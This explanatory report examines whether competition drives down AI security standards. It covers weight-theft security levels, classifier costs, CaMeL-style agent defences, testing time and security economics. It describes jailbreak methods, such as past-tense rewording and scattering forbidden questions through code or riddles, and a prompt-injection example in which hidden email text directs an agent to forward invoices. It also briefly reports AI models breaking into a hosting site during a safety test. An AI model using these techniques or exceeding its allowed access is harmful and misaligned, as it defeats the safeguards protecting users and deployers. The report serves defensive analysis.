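# How commercial pressure can drive down security standards for AI models

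## What security standards for AI models are and what would count as a race to the bottom

An AI model is a computer program trained on large amounts of data to do work such as writing text, answering questions or producing software. Companies compete hard to sell these models and the products that contain them, and each gains by charging less and releasing earlier than the others. Security work costs money, delays releases and can make a product less useful. Some researchers worry that this pressure leads companies to protect their models less well than they should, and that when one company cuts corners on security, others have a reason to do the same. This spiral is usually called a race to the bottom.

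A *developer* trains a model, and a *deployer* builds it into a product or uses it in its own work. If a bank puts a chatbot on its website, the bank is the deployer and the company that trained the chatbot's model is the developer. *Frontier developers*, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train some of the most capable models in the world. A *security standard* here means the level of protection against theft, manipulation and misuse that a company actually applies to a model or promises to apply. The protection a company applies can differ from what it promises, and either can weaken.

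### Four kinds of security

Stealing a model means copying its *model weights*, the learned numbers that make it up. The American research organisation RAND explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and can then run the model without restrictions or monitoring. One of Meta's language models leaked onto the internet in 2023, and the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, and anyone can download and run the resulting *open-weight model*. Guarding copies of it is then pointless, though the decision to publish is itself a security decision.

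Misuse by customers is a separate problem. Developers add *safeguards*, which are measures to prevent misuse. They may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or add a *classifier*, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks the dangerous ones. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid, and it can be simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites research in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get round safety training, for example by asking how people used to make a weapon instead of how to make one.

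In a *prompt injection*, an attacker, usually an outsider rather than the user, hides hostile instructions in material that an AI agent reads. An agent is a model that can act, for instance by opening files or sending messages. For example, a manager might use an agent to sort email. A stranger sends the manager an email with a line of white text on a white background, telling the agent to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. The agent may obey without the manager ever noticing. Security specialists call a successful attack of this kind agent hijacking.

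Finally, an organisation can check a model or tool before using it. A hospital that wants software to summarise patients' letters can ask who made the underlying model and where the data will go. It can also *red-team* the system, which means attacking it, or paying outsiders to attack it, to find weaknesses. If the testers were rushed, a clean result is only weak evidence that the system is secure. Bengio and colleagues warn that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

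A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. It might guard its weights well but sell a chatbot that is easy to jailbreak. A claim that "security" has fallen therefore means little unless the kind of security is specified.

### Five levels for guarding weights

RAND proposed five security levels for protecting model weights from theft, SL1 to SL5, after interviewing about thirty experts and listing 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in. Each level is defined by the type of attacker it is meant to stop, and its measures are RAND's best estimate of the minimum needed to do so. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

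| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
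| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters because SL2 offers no defence against a company's own staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at SL5, the top of the scale, as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues lead a non-profit task force that includes security staff from frontier developers, and their draft standard sets out what companies must start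 building now to have SL5 within reach by 2028 or 2029. The aim is for a developer to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to, though the draft doesn't require any developer to make that choice.

Companies do not publicly state their security level, so outsiders mostly have to guess it. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker's personal estimate was that most frontier developers were at the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some held that SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

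Besides the weights, the know-how behind AI models is worth stealing, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five-level approach to this know-how.

### Who sets the standards

AI developers mostly set their own security standards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework", a document describing how the company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Many of these contain if-then commitments, under which the company will apply a certain protection if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability. The company chooses both the ability and the protection, and judges whether a model has crossed the line. It can also change the commitment, as Anthropic did in 2026. Before a model is released, outsiders have no established way to validate the developer's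 decision that a risk is acceptable.

Deployers set a standard through what they buy, what they check first and what they allow an agent to access. Governments have begun to add their own. The European Union has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, China has an AI Safety Governance Framework, and the G7 countries run a scheme for companies to report on their own practices. In early 2026 most of these initiatives were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had started to turn some practices into legal requirements. The five security levels are also voluntary, and RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

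### The race to the bottom

The phrase "race to the bottom" comes from an argument about American company law. A business can incorporate in a state where it does little or no trade, and states earn money from incorporations. In 1933 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in a case about Florida's tax on chain stores, described states loosening their rules to attract companies as a race of laxity. The legal scholar William Cary later used the image to attack Delaware, which had won most of the incorporation business. Other writers extended it to taxes, labour law and environmental rules. The evidence in those areas is mixed. Some of California's strict environmental standards spread to other states, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom.

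A race to the bottom occurs when competitors lower a standard in response to one another until all are below the level they would have chosen together. In AI security, the competitors are companies, and they lower their own practices or promises. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI, describes how this could happen. Suppose two developers each test a new model for three months before release. One cuts the testing to a month and gets to market first. The other loses customers while it keeps to three months, so it cuts its testing too. Both end up with roughly their original market share, and both sell riskier models. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by not cooperating.

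The argument assumes, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge, that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Latecomers sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. In those cases, developers gain less from speed and have less reason to cut corners.

Not every race of this kind is bad overall. A price war leaves sellers worse off than if they had all kept their prices up, but buyers gain from it. A race on security is harmful because much of the harm is an *externality*, meaning that it falls on people who didn't make the decision. Competition also need not push standards down to an unacceptable level. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have raised the bottom in that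 industry to a level that regulators and consumers accept.

### Telling a race from other kinds of weak security

Plenty of weak security has nothing to do with racing, and sometimes a company is simply careless. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, recount how OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed a sign in the code for training GPT-2, an early language model, and so rewarded it for producing the most offensive text it could. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. Grey and Segerie treat indifference separately, as when a company learns that its product is harmful and keeps selling it. But they also say that competition might make AI developers behave this way, so indifference can be hard to distinguish from racing. To tell them apart, one has to ask whether the company would have done the same without rivals.

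Sometimes security is weak because nobody knows how to make it stronger. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to screen all outside data for hidden attacks, but concede that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. If every company's agents are open to prompt injection because no reliable fix exists, the weakness alone is not evidence that competition lowered security standards. The decision to sell such an agent anyway, with access to a customer's email, might be evidence that it did.

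A low standard is sometimes the right one. A model that can do little damage does not need protection from foreign intelligence services, and the higher security levels cost money and reduce productivity and convenience. RAND states that its levels do not imply how much security any given model requires.

To count as a race to the bottom, then, a weak standard has to pass three tests:

1. The standard falls, either absolutely or relative to the danger.
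2. Rivals' conduct is the cause.
3. The companies would prefer a higher standard if all kept it.

Security can improve and still fall relative to the danger. A developer may move from SL2 to SL3 while its models become valuable enough that a state would spend a billion dollars to steal them. Thiergart and colleagues treat a company close to fully automating AI research as a primary case for SL5. At SL3, such a company would be better protected than ever but further than before from the security it needed. Claims of a relative fall are much easier to make than to check, because they depend on estimates of the danger, and experts disagree about those.

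Two companies that cut their testing in the same year may both be responding to impatient investors, or to customers who never asked about security, rather than to each other. Better evidence that competition was the cause would be an internal document that cites a competitor's release date, or a written policy that makes a company's protections depend on what other companies do.

Companies are in a race to the bottom if they would welcome a rule that bound them all to a higher security standard. Some companies might skimp even if they were guaranteed that every competitor would keep the higher standard, because the losses fall on strangers. That is an ordinary externality. Since competition isn't the cause, an agreement among the companies would achieve little, and someone outside would have to impose the standard. Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would prefer risk levels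 closer to what is best for society, but they are inside the industry, and a company can profess that preference without acting on it.

### How strong the evidence looked in 2026

The broadest recent assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues list market failures among four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk. They write that companies have less reason to spend on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. They give the example of a system that helps someone create sexual images of a person without consent, where the harm to the victim never appears in the developer's accounts. Legal liability could in principle make developers pay for such harms, but it is unclear how well existing law can do so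 when responsibility is spread across developers, deployers and users.

They are more guarded about rivalry itself. Firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face" a disadvantage against faster ones, and a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. These incentives do not show that standards have fallen. They note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is "limited evidence on their long-term effectiveness". The evidence is limited because there is little incident reporting or monitoring, so outsiders cannot easily tell how consistently companies apply their measures or how much risk those measures remove.

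Bengio and colleagues also judge that general-purpose AI systems are, on the whole, becoming more reliable and secure. That is hard to reconcile with a claim that security is generally falling in absolute terms, though it may not be improving as fast as the danger is growing.

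## What security work costs in money, time and usefulness

The more a company gains by doing less security work, the more competition pushes it to do less. Dropping a safeguard that costs almost nothing gives a company no edge over its rivals, but it has a real incentive to drop one that adds a quarter to its computing bill or makes its product noticeably worse. Some of these effects have been measured in published work, mostly by the people who built the safeguards. For others, such as the time that testing takes, the evidence comes mostly from insiders' accounts.

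### Computing and mistaken refusals

Anthropic screens some of its models' conversations with Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts from a "constitution", a written list of rules that separates harmless subjects, such as school chemistry, from forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model uses the rules to generate a large set of invented conversations, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it and estimates, after each token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. (Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers usually charge by the token.) If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer, even in mid-sentence.

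The classifiers are also language models, so they use computing power on every conversation, including the great majority that have nothing to do with weapons. They added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. For a service that spends $100 million a year running its model and answers a million prompts a day, they would add almost $24 million a year in costs and 3,800 refusals a day, most of them presumably of harmless requests.

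In return, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, against 14% without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues also report that people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a subject. But that prototype refused far more requests than the later version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic had red-teamers attack a more practical system of the same design, they found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight test questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Part of the reduction in refusals probably came from weaker security.

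Some of the successful attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden question through computer code, or told the model to answer in riddles, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked suspicious on its own. Anthropic first responded with a classifier that checks the prompt and answer together. It halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious flaws, but used 50% more computing power than the two classifiers it replaced.

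Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computing required by adding a light first check, which looks at everything and passes only suspicious conversations to the larger classifier. The lightest check they found is a linear probe, a small calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. By their estimate, a probe on one mid-sized open-weight model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate model takes about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe passes on roughly 5.5% of traffic, and the extra computing is 3.5% of what the previous generation needed. If that generation still added about 24%, the new one adds less than 1%. Anthropic ran it silently on real traffic for a month, and it would have refused one prompt in 2,000. Red-teamers who attacked it for about 1,700 hours found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak.

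These figures come from the company that sells the protected models, and they cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which most customers never ask about. Hacking is harder to screen, because security staff and criminals ask many of the same questions. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more of the legitimate ones, according to its system card, Anthropic's published account of its tests on the model.

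### What a protected agent can no longer do

Filters have more trouble with prompt injection, because a hostile instruction can look like any other sentence in an email. An alternative is to design the agent to limit what such an instruction can make it do. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this with two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. The first model, the planner, sees only the user's request and writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague. The second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it cannot send email or use any other tool. A hostile line in the notes may spoil the summary, but it cannot add a step that sends the notes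 to a stranger, because the planner finished the program before the second model read the notes.

The design is secure because the planner cannot read the data the agent handles, but this restriction also makes the agent less useful. The planner cannot adjust the plan when the data contains something unexpected, and it needs the data's format in advance. The agent cannot do some tasks at all. For example, if a user asks it to do whatever a client requests in her latest email, the planner cannot lay out the steps because they are in an email it is not allowed to read.

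*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, such as paying bills and booking travel, into which testers plant hostile instructions. When there was no attack, an undefended agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o finished 83% of the tasks, compared with about 54% for an agent protected by a defence called CaMeL. Bhagwatkar and colleagues took the CaMeL figure from its makers because they could not fully reproduce the result. Attacks succeeded 58% of the time against the undefended agent and never against CaMeL. Under attack, the undefended agent finished only 50% of its tasks, while the agent with CaMeL still finished about 54%. CaMeL therefore reduced the number of tasks completed only when there was no attack, so a company that thinks attacks are rare will see it mostly as a hindrance.

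How much CaMeL reduces an agent's task success varies a great deal with the model and the set-up. In *AgentSys* (2026), an agent with CaMeL finished only 30% of AgentDojo's tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 professional tasks shared among several agents. Success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They also found that when one agent passed text from a database to another as part of an instruction, the second agent's planner read it and obeyed the attacker, even though both agents used CaMeL. Fixing this lowered success by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest models.

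Agents that use a computer by viewing the screen and clicking are harder to protect, because the planner has to allow for every pop-up and login page without seeing any of them. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The protected agents kept at most 57% of a frontier model's performance when allowed five attempts at each task, and the figure fell to 28% on the first attempt. They used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Adding a check against fake buttons raised that to 6.57 times, and attackers could still get past the check.

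The CaMeL defence also uses more tokens and makes customers wait longer. *Kairos* (2026) repeats the CaMeL team's own estimate that, for ordinary agents, it uses two and a half to three times the usual number of tokens. In *ToolFence* (2026), the average task took 6.3 seconds without a defence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL, and *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL makes tasks ten to a hundred times slower. All three papers propose competing designs, so their authors had little reason to tune CaMeL for speed, but customers will still notice when a task that used to take six seconds takes over a minute.

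Switching off parts of an agent is simpler. OpenAI offers an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits web browsing to stored copies of pages so that an attacker cannot use a live request to send data out. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* lists other features users lose, including agent mode and deep research. OpenAI says the setting comes "at the expense of disabling or limiting some useful features" and considers it unnecessary for most people. Those people keep the useful features and the risk of attack that comes with them. This trade-off is part of the reason companies release agents they know are vulnerable to prompt injection.

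### Testing time and staff time

Testing before release costs a company more than the testers' fees, because the new model earns nothing in the meantime. In July 2026, several outside testers described how little time they were getting to study models before release. Some had days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer capped the number of requests, so they reached the limit before they could test thoroughly. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays an earlier Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving its testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

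These accounts come from testers, several of them anonymous, who naturally want more time, and they don't show how many releases were affected. Nor do they establish that rivalry is the cause, although Axios reports them in the context of a race to bring models to market. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, explained it differently, saying that developers let outsiders in voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". That makes it hard for testers to insist on more time.

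Meanwhile, the tests are becoming more expensive. Models do so well on the standard hacking tests that a high score reveals little. David Slater of Armadin, a red-teaming company, claimed in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that its AI agents had beaten every public one within four weeks. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios he had been asked for a harder test, in which a model would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal would need to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it, which a frontier developer could afford far more easily than a small testing company. One frontier developer dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model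 could look for new flaws on the open internet, which would be cheaper for the developer but would leave the risk with whoever runs the software.

Some testers want to start while a model is still in training, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. The week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a safety test. If testing started earlier, the developer would have to pay to give outsiders more access and to build stronger barriers around the tests.

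Guarding model weights takes up a developer's staff time. At SL3, a researcher who wants to compare two versions of a model can no longer copy both to a convenient machine, and has to use the software that guards the weights or wait for a colleague to extend it. On SL5's isolated network, staff can no longer readily do routine tasks such as looking something up online or downloading a new code library.

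The friction that security controls add to daily work is easy to overlook because it appears on no bill and is spread over many slightly slower days, in companies whose main asset is the speed of their research. It is also easy to exaggerate, since an engineer who dislikes the controls can blame them for any delay. The friction may be substantial, because the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues prepares developers to switch to SL5 when they need it, not to work at it all the time. If a company could work at SL5 without losing much, it would have little reason to hold it in reserve.

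### Whether cheaper models are weaker

A developer can also save money on the model itself, though there is reason to expect some loss of security. *Distillation* trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. If the examples are mostly everyday answers, the small model may learn the skills but miss some of the refusals. *Quantisation* stores the weights at lower precision, for instance with 4 bits each instead of 16, which cuts the memory they need to a quarter. The rounding slightly changes the model's behaviour, so it might now answer a request that it only just refused before. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on narrower material, such as a company's past conversations with customers, and can weaken behaviour that the new material never exercises. A small model may also be worse at distinguishing its user's instructions from other text it reads.

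These are reasons to test a model again after making it cheaper, but they do not establish that it will be weaker, and some measurements show the opposite. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to follow its operator's instructions more faithfully. On the easiest AgentDojo tasks, the attack success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.9%, and the share of real tasks the model finished under attack rose from 25% to 32%. A second kind of training reduced successful attacks to zero but lost some of the gain in usefulness. Because the purpose of the training matters, a company that fine-tunes a model on sales conversations should not expect the same result.

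Distillation can also work well. Anthropic's probe was trained on the scores of a much larger classifier, and Cunningham and colleagues found that it caught jailbreaks almost as well as a separate classifier built on a small Claude model. Copying a whole model's caution is likely to be harder, because a probe has only one narrow task. The worry about quantisation and borderline refusals is still inferred from how the method works, and the effect will depend on how coarse the rounding is.

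There is better evidence on size. Comparisons between companies, such as the US government's tests of Chinese models, don't separate the effect of a model's price from the effect of its maker's habits, so comparing models from one developer is more informative. The system card for Claude Opus 5 does this for prompt injection. Anthropic ran the first three tests below without added safeguards and with the models reasoning at length before acting. The last column comes from a separate benchmark in the same card, as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Of the Anthropic ranges in the table, Mythos is the most capable and Sonnet is the cheapest. Opus 4.8 is the predecessor of Opus 5.

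| Model | Coding: attempts that succeeded | Computer use: attempts that succeeded | Web browsing: attempts that succeeded | Benchmark: attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 5.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 5.5% |

Sonnet 5, the cheap model, is less secure than Opus 5 on two of the four tests and more secure on the other two. In web browsing it did far better than Mythos 5, the most capable of the four models. The computer-use test had only 14 scenarios, and attackers succeeded in four against Sonnet 5 and one against Opus 5, so that gap could be partly luck. On three of the four tests, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ much more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 do, which suggests that recent training matters more than size.

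A less obvious way to economise is to let a model reason less before it acts. This raised the success rate of computer-use attacks against Sonnet 5 from 2.25% to 6.04%, but made no clear difference for Opus 5. Safeguards outside the model could also make up for a weak model. When Anthropic added its strongest safeguards in the browsing test, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and almost none succeeded against Opus 4.8.

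OpenAI's range fits the expected pattern better. On the benchmark that Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Anthropic, a competitor, published those numbers, though it had no obvious reason to favour one OpenAI model over another. Google's models showed the opposite order. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attackers hijacked the undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, 2.1% of the time and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.6%. The small model also finished only 28% of its legitimate tasks, so it was probably too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions either.

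A cheap model can be secure if its developer works at it. This matters because companies often use cheap models for jobs where attackers can reach them. Anthropic advertises *Claude Haiku 5.5*, a low-cost model, for filling in forms, moving information between apps, and handling parts of a job that a stronger model delegates to it.

### Cheaper defences

Defences for agents are getting cheaper, as classifiers have. *Kairos* adds 17.7% to the tokens an agent uses when nobody is attacking. With *ToolFence*, the average task takes 10.3 seconds, against 81.7 for CaMeL, because fixed rules approve the expected steps and a model reviews only the unexpected ones. *CapLite* (2026), a defence for agents that run on small models, used 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent and 93,700 for CaMeL, and it let no attack through. Under attack, though, it completed 6 to 12 percentage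 points fewer tasks than three looser defences, each of which let through more than 200 attacks. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) also found defences that reduced token use, because the agent took fewer turns and had less to read.

If safeguards keep getting cheaper, cost will explain less of the remaining weak security. Skipping a safeguard that uses 1% of its computing saves a company too little to gain on its competitors, so carelessness becomes a more likely explanation than competition. But the engineering still costs money. Anthropic's classifiers took two rounds of research and thousands of hours of red-teaming, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A developer with millions of customers can absorb these costs far more easily than a small one.

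It is also hard to tell whether a cheap defence works as well as an expensive one. Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark with one extra model, which removes suspicious instructions from whatever the agent's tools return. The agent still finished 74% of its tasks, far more than with CaMeL. They concluded that the field needed harder tests, because the attacks in the existing ones were weak. Without any defence, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues built, but on the benchmark in Anthropic's system card, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time. A company that relied on the easier test could decide that it needed no defence.

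## Why a single company spends less on security than society would want

A company with no competitors could still protect its AI models less well than society would want. Security economists worked out the main reasons in the early 2000s. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His reasoning about cash machines and Windows also applies to AI models, though it fits some kinds of security better than others.

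### Losses that fall on other people

In the United States, when a customer disputed a cash withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. Anderson concludes that trouble is likely whenever the party who could protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails.

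British banks were careless about security even though they spent more on it than American banks. Anderson and Moore (2006) explain in *The Economics of Information Security* that British bank staff became lazy because they knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. Because bad incentives can produce sloppy work even on a generous budget, a developer's security spending is an unreliable guide to how well it protects its models.

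Anderson also repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might happily pay $100 for anti-virus software to protect themselves, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft. Similarly, a company that deploys an AI agent will pay to keep its own files from leaking, but has much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops the agent from sending fraudulent emails to strangers.

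A developer's share of the losses depends on the kind of security failure. If someone steals its model weights, a rival may get for nothing what cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The developer therefore has its own reason to guard them, although it still won't count the harm a thief might do to others with the model. With misuse, the developer's share is much smaller. If a fraudster uses a jailbroken chatbot to write letters to pensioners, the pensioners lose their savings, while the developer collects the subscription fee and may get some bad publicity if anyone traces the letters. Prompt injection falls somewhere in between. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that acts on poisoned material it has retrieved, where the loss may fall on whoever is dealing with the agent. On this reasoning, developers are likely to be keener to protect their weights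 than to prevent misuse.

Outsiders can lose much more from a cyberattack than the victim does. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) studied the 2017 NotPetya attack, the most damaging cyberattack in history. The disruption spread from the companies it hit to their customers, amplifying the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more, which is worrying for businesses that rely on one developer's model. NotPetya was an extreme case, though, and most breaches presumably spread less.

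AI agents may also create a shared risk that no single company has reason to reduce. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which companies' AI agents divert some of their computing power to unauthorised tasks. As the agents divert more in total, a loss that hits every company becomes more likely. Investors take account of their own exposure to that loss but treat its probability as fixed, since one company's agents barely change it. Under certain conditions, companies then install more AI than is good for people overall. This does not hold in every case, since Pinter also constructs a two-industry example in which companies install too little AI in one industry.

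The broader argument is relatively uncontroversial. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the White House Council of Economic Advisers warned that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity by private companies.

### Security that buyers cannot see

Customers could correct some of this by paying more for secure products, but only if they could recognise them. The economist George Akerlof explained this problem in 1970 through the market for used cars. In Anderson's version, a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price. Once buyers notice that only lemons are for sale, the price drops to $1,000, and the good cars stay off the market even though some buyers would gladly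 pay $3,000 for one.

Suppose a bank is choosing between two customer-service agents. One costs $100,000 a year, and the other costs $130,000 because its developer has spent more on defences against prompt injection. The bank can find out in an afternoon which agent gives better answers, but it can't easily tell which would withstand a skilled attacker, and both developers will claim theirs would. If the bank buys the cheaper one, the more careful developer earns nothing from its extra work. A developer with no competitors would have the same difficulty, because it couldn't charge extra for protection it couldn't prove.

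Anderson and Moore add that even the seller often does not know how secure its software is. This is true of AI models, because the same model can look secure in an easy test and vulnerable in a harder one, as GPT-5.5 did. A salesperson could quote the better result and sincerely believe that the model is secure.

An audit or certificate is useful to buyers because it is hard to fake, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, so outside evaluation should help, but it can also go wrong. Anderson describes the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, in which the seller chooses and pays the evaluator. This gave sellers a reason to look for whoever would ask the fewest questions. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputed cases, and the scheme had not worked satisfactorily in any of them.

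Outsiders can test some of an AI model's security. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, and some developers publish how often attacks succeed. The protection around model weights is much harder to see from outside. Even if customers could see it, many would not pay for it, because the theft of a developer's weights does them little direct harm. The main problem with weight security is that the losses fall on other people.

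### Rewards for arriving early

Anderson lists three features of information technology markets that favour the first company to enter. A product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy is expensive to make while later copies cost almost nothing, and customers find it costly to switch. A company that wins customers early can therefore keep them for years. Anderson calls the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets.

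Security can also drive away the outside developers a new product needs. An operating system attracts users only if other companies write programs for it, and strict security makes those programs harder to write. Anderson and Moore observe that sellers of such platforms commonly ignore security while they are building their market position. Once customers depend on the product, the same sellers add more security than necessary to make it harder for them to leave.

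AI only partly fits this description. A frontier model is expensive to run as well as to train, so each additional customer adds substantial cost. Switching can also be easy. A business that uses a model only to summarise documents may be able to replace it by changing a few lines of code. An agent is harder to replace if the business has connected it to email, calendars and accounts and spent months adjusting its instructions, because the business would have to redo most of that work and test everything again. The reward for arriving early is therefore probably larger for agents, which are also the products most exposed to prompt injection.

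Anderson cites a result from economics that the value of a customer base should equal the total cost of switching for all those customers. If 10,000 businesses would each have to spend $5,000 to change to another agent, they are worth $50 million to the company that has them. A developer that expected to win them by releasing three months earlier would need a very good reason to use those months for testing. This pressure depends on there being competitors, but none of them has to lower its security standard first, because the prospect of winning the customers is enough incentive to release early.

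### How much security is worth buying

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives a simple formula for how much a company should spend on security. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that come in bursts, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies it to AI supply chains.

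The calculation starts with v, the probability that an attack would succeed if the company bought no additional security. If the company spends z dollars, that probability falls to

S = v / (αz + 1)

where α measures how much good each dollar does. (Gordon and Loeb allow the bottom of the fraction to be raised to a power. This is the simplest case.) Spending has diminishing returns. If v is 0.4 and α is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the risk from 40% to 20%, but the next halving costs $200,000 and the one after that $400,000.

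A breach would cost the company L dollars. Strictly, L also includes the chance that anyone attacks at all, so a $20 million loss with a 50% chance of an attack counts as $10 million. The company chooses z to maximise

(v − S)L − z

which is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends. It should stop when the last dollar of security prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Solving for z gives

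z = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

Suppose a breach would cost an AI company $10 million. Then vαL is 40, its square root is about 6.32, and the company does best by spending about $532,000 on security. The remaining risk of a breach is 0.4 divided by 6.32, or about 6.3%.

Now suppose the same breach would cost the company $10 million and other people $30 million, for a total of $40 million. The best spending for society is about $1,165,000, which leaves a 3.2% risk of a breach. The company spends less than half that amount on security, even though it has made no mistake and has no rival.

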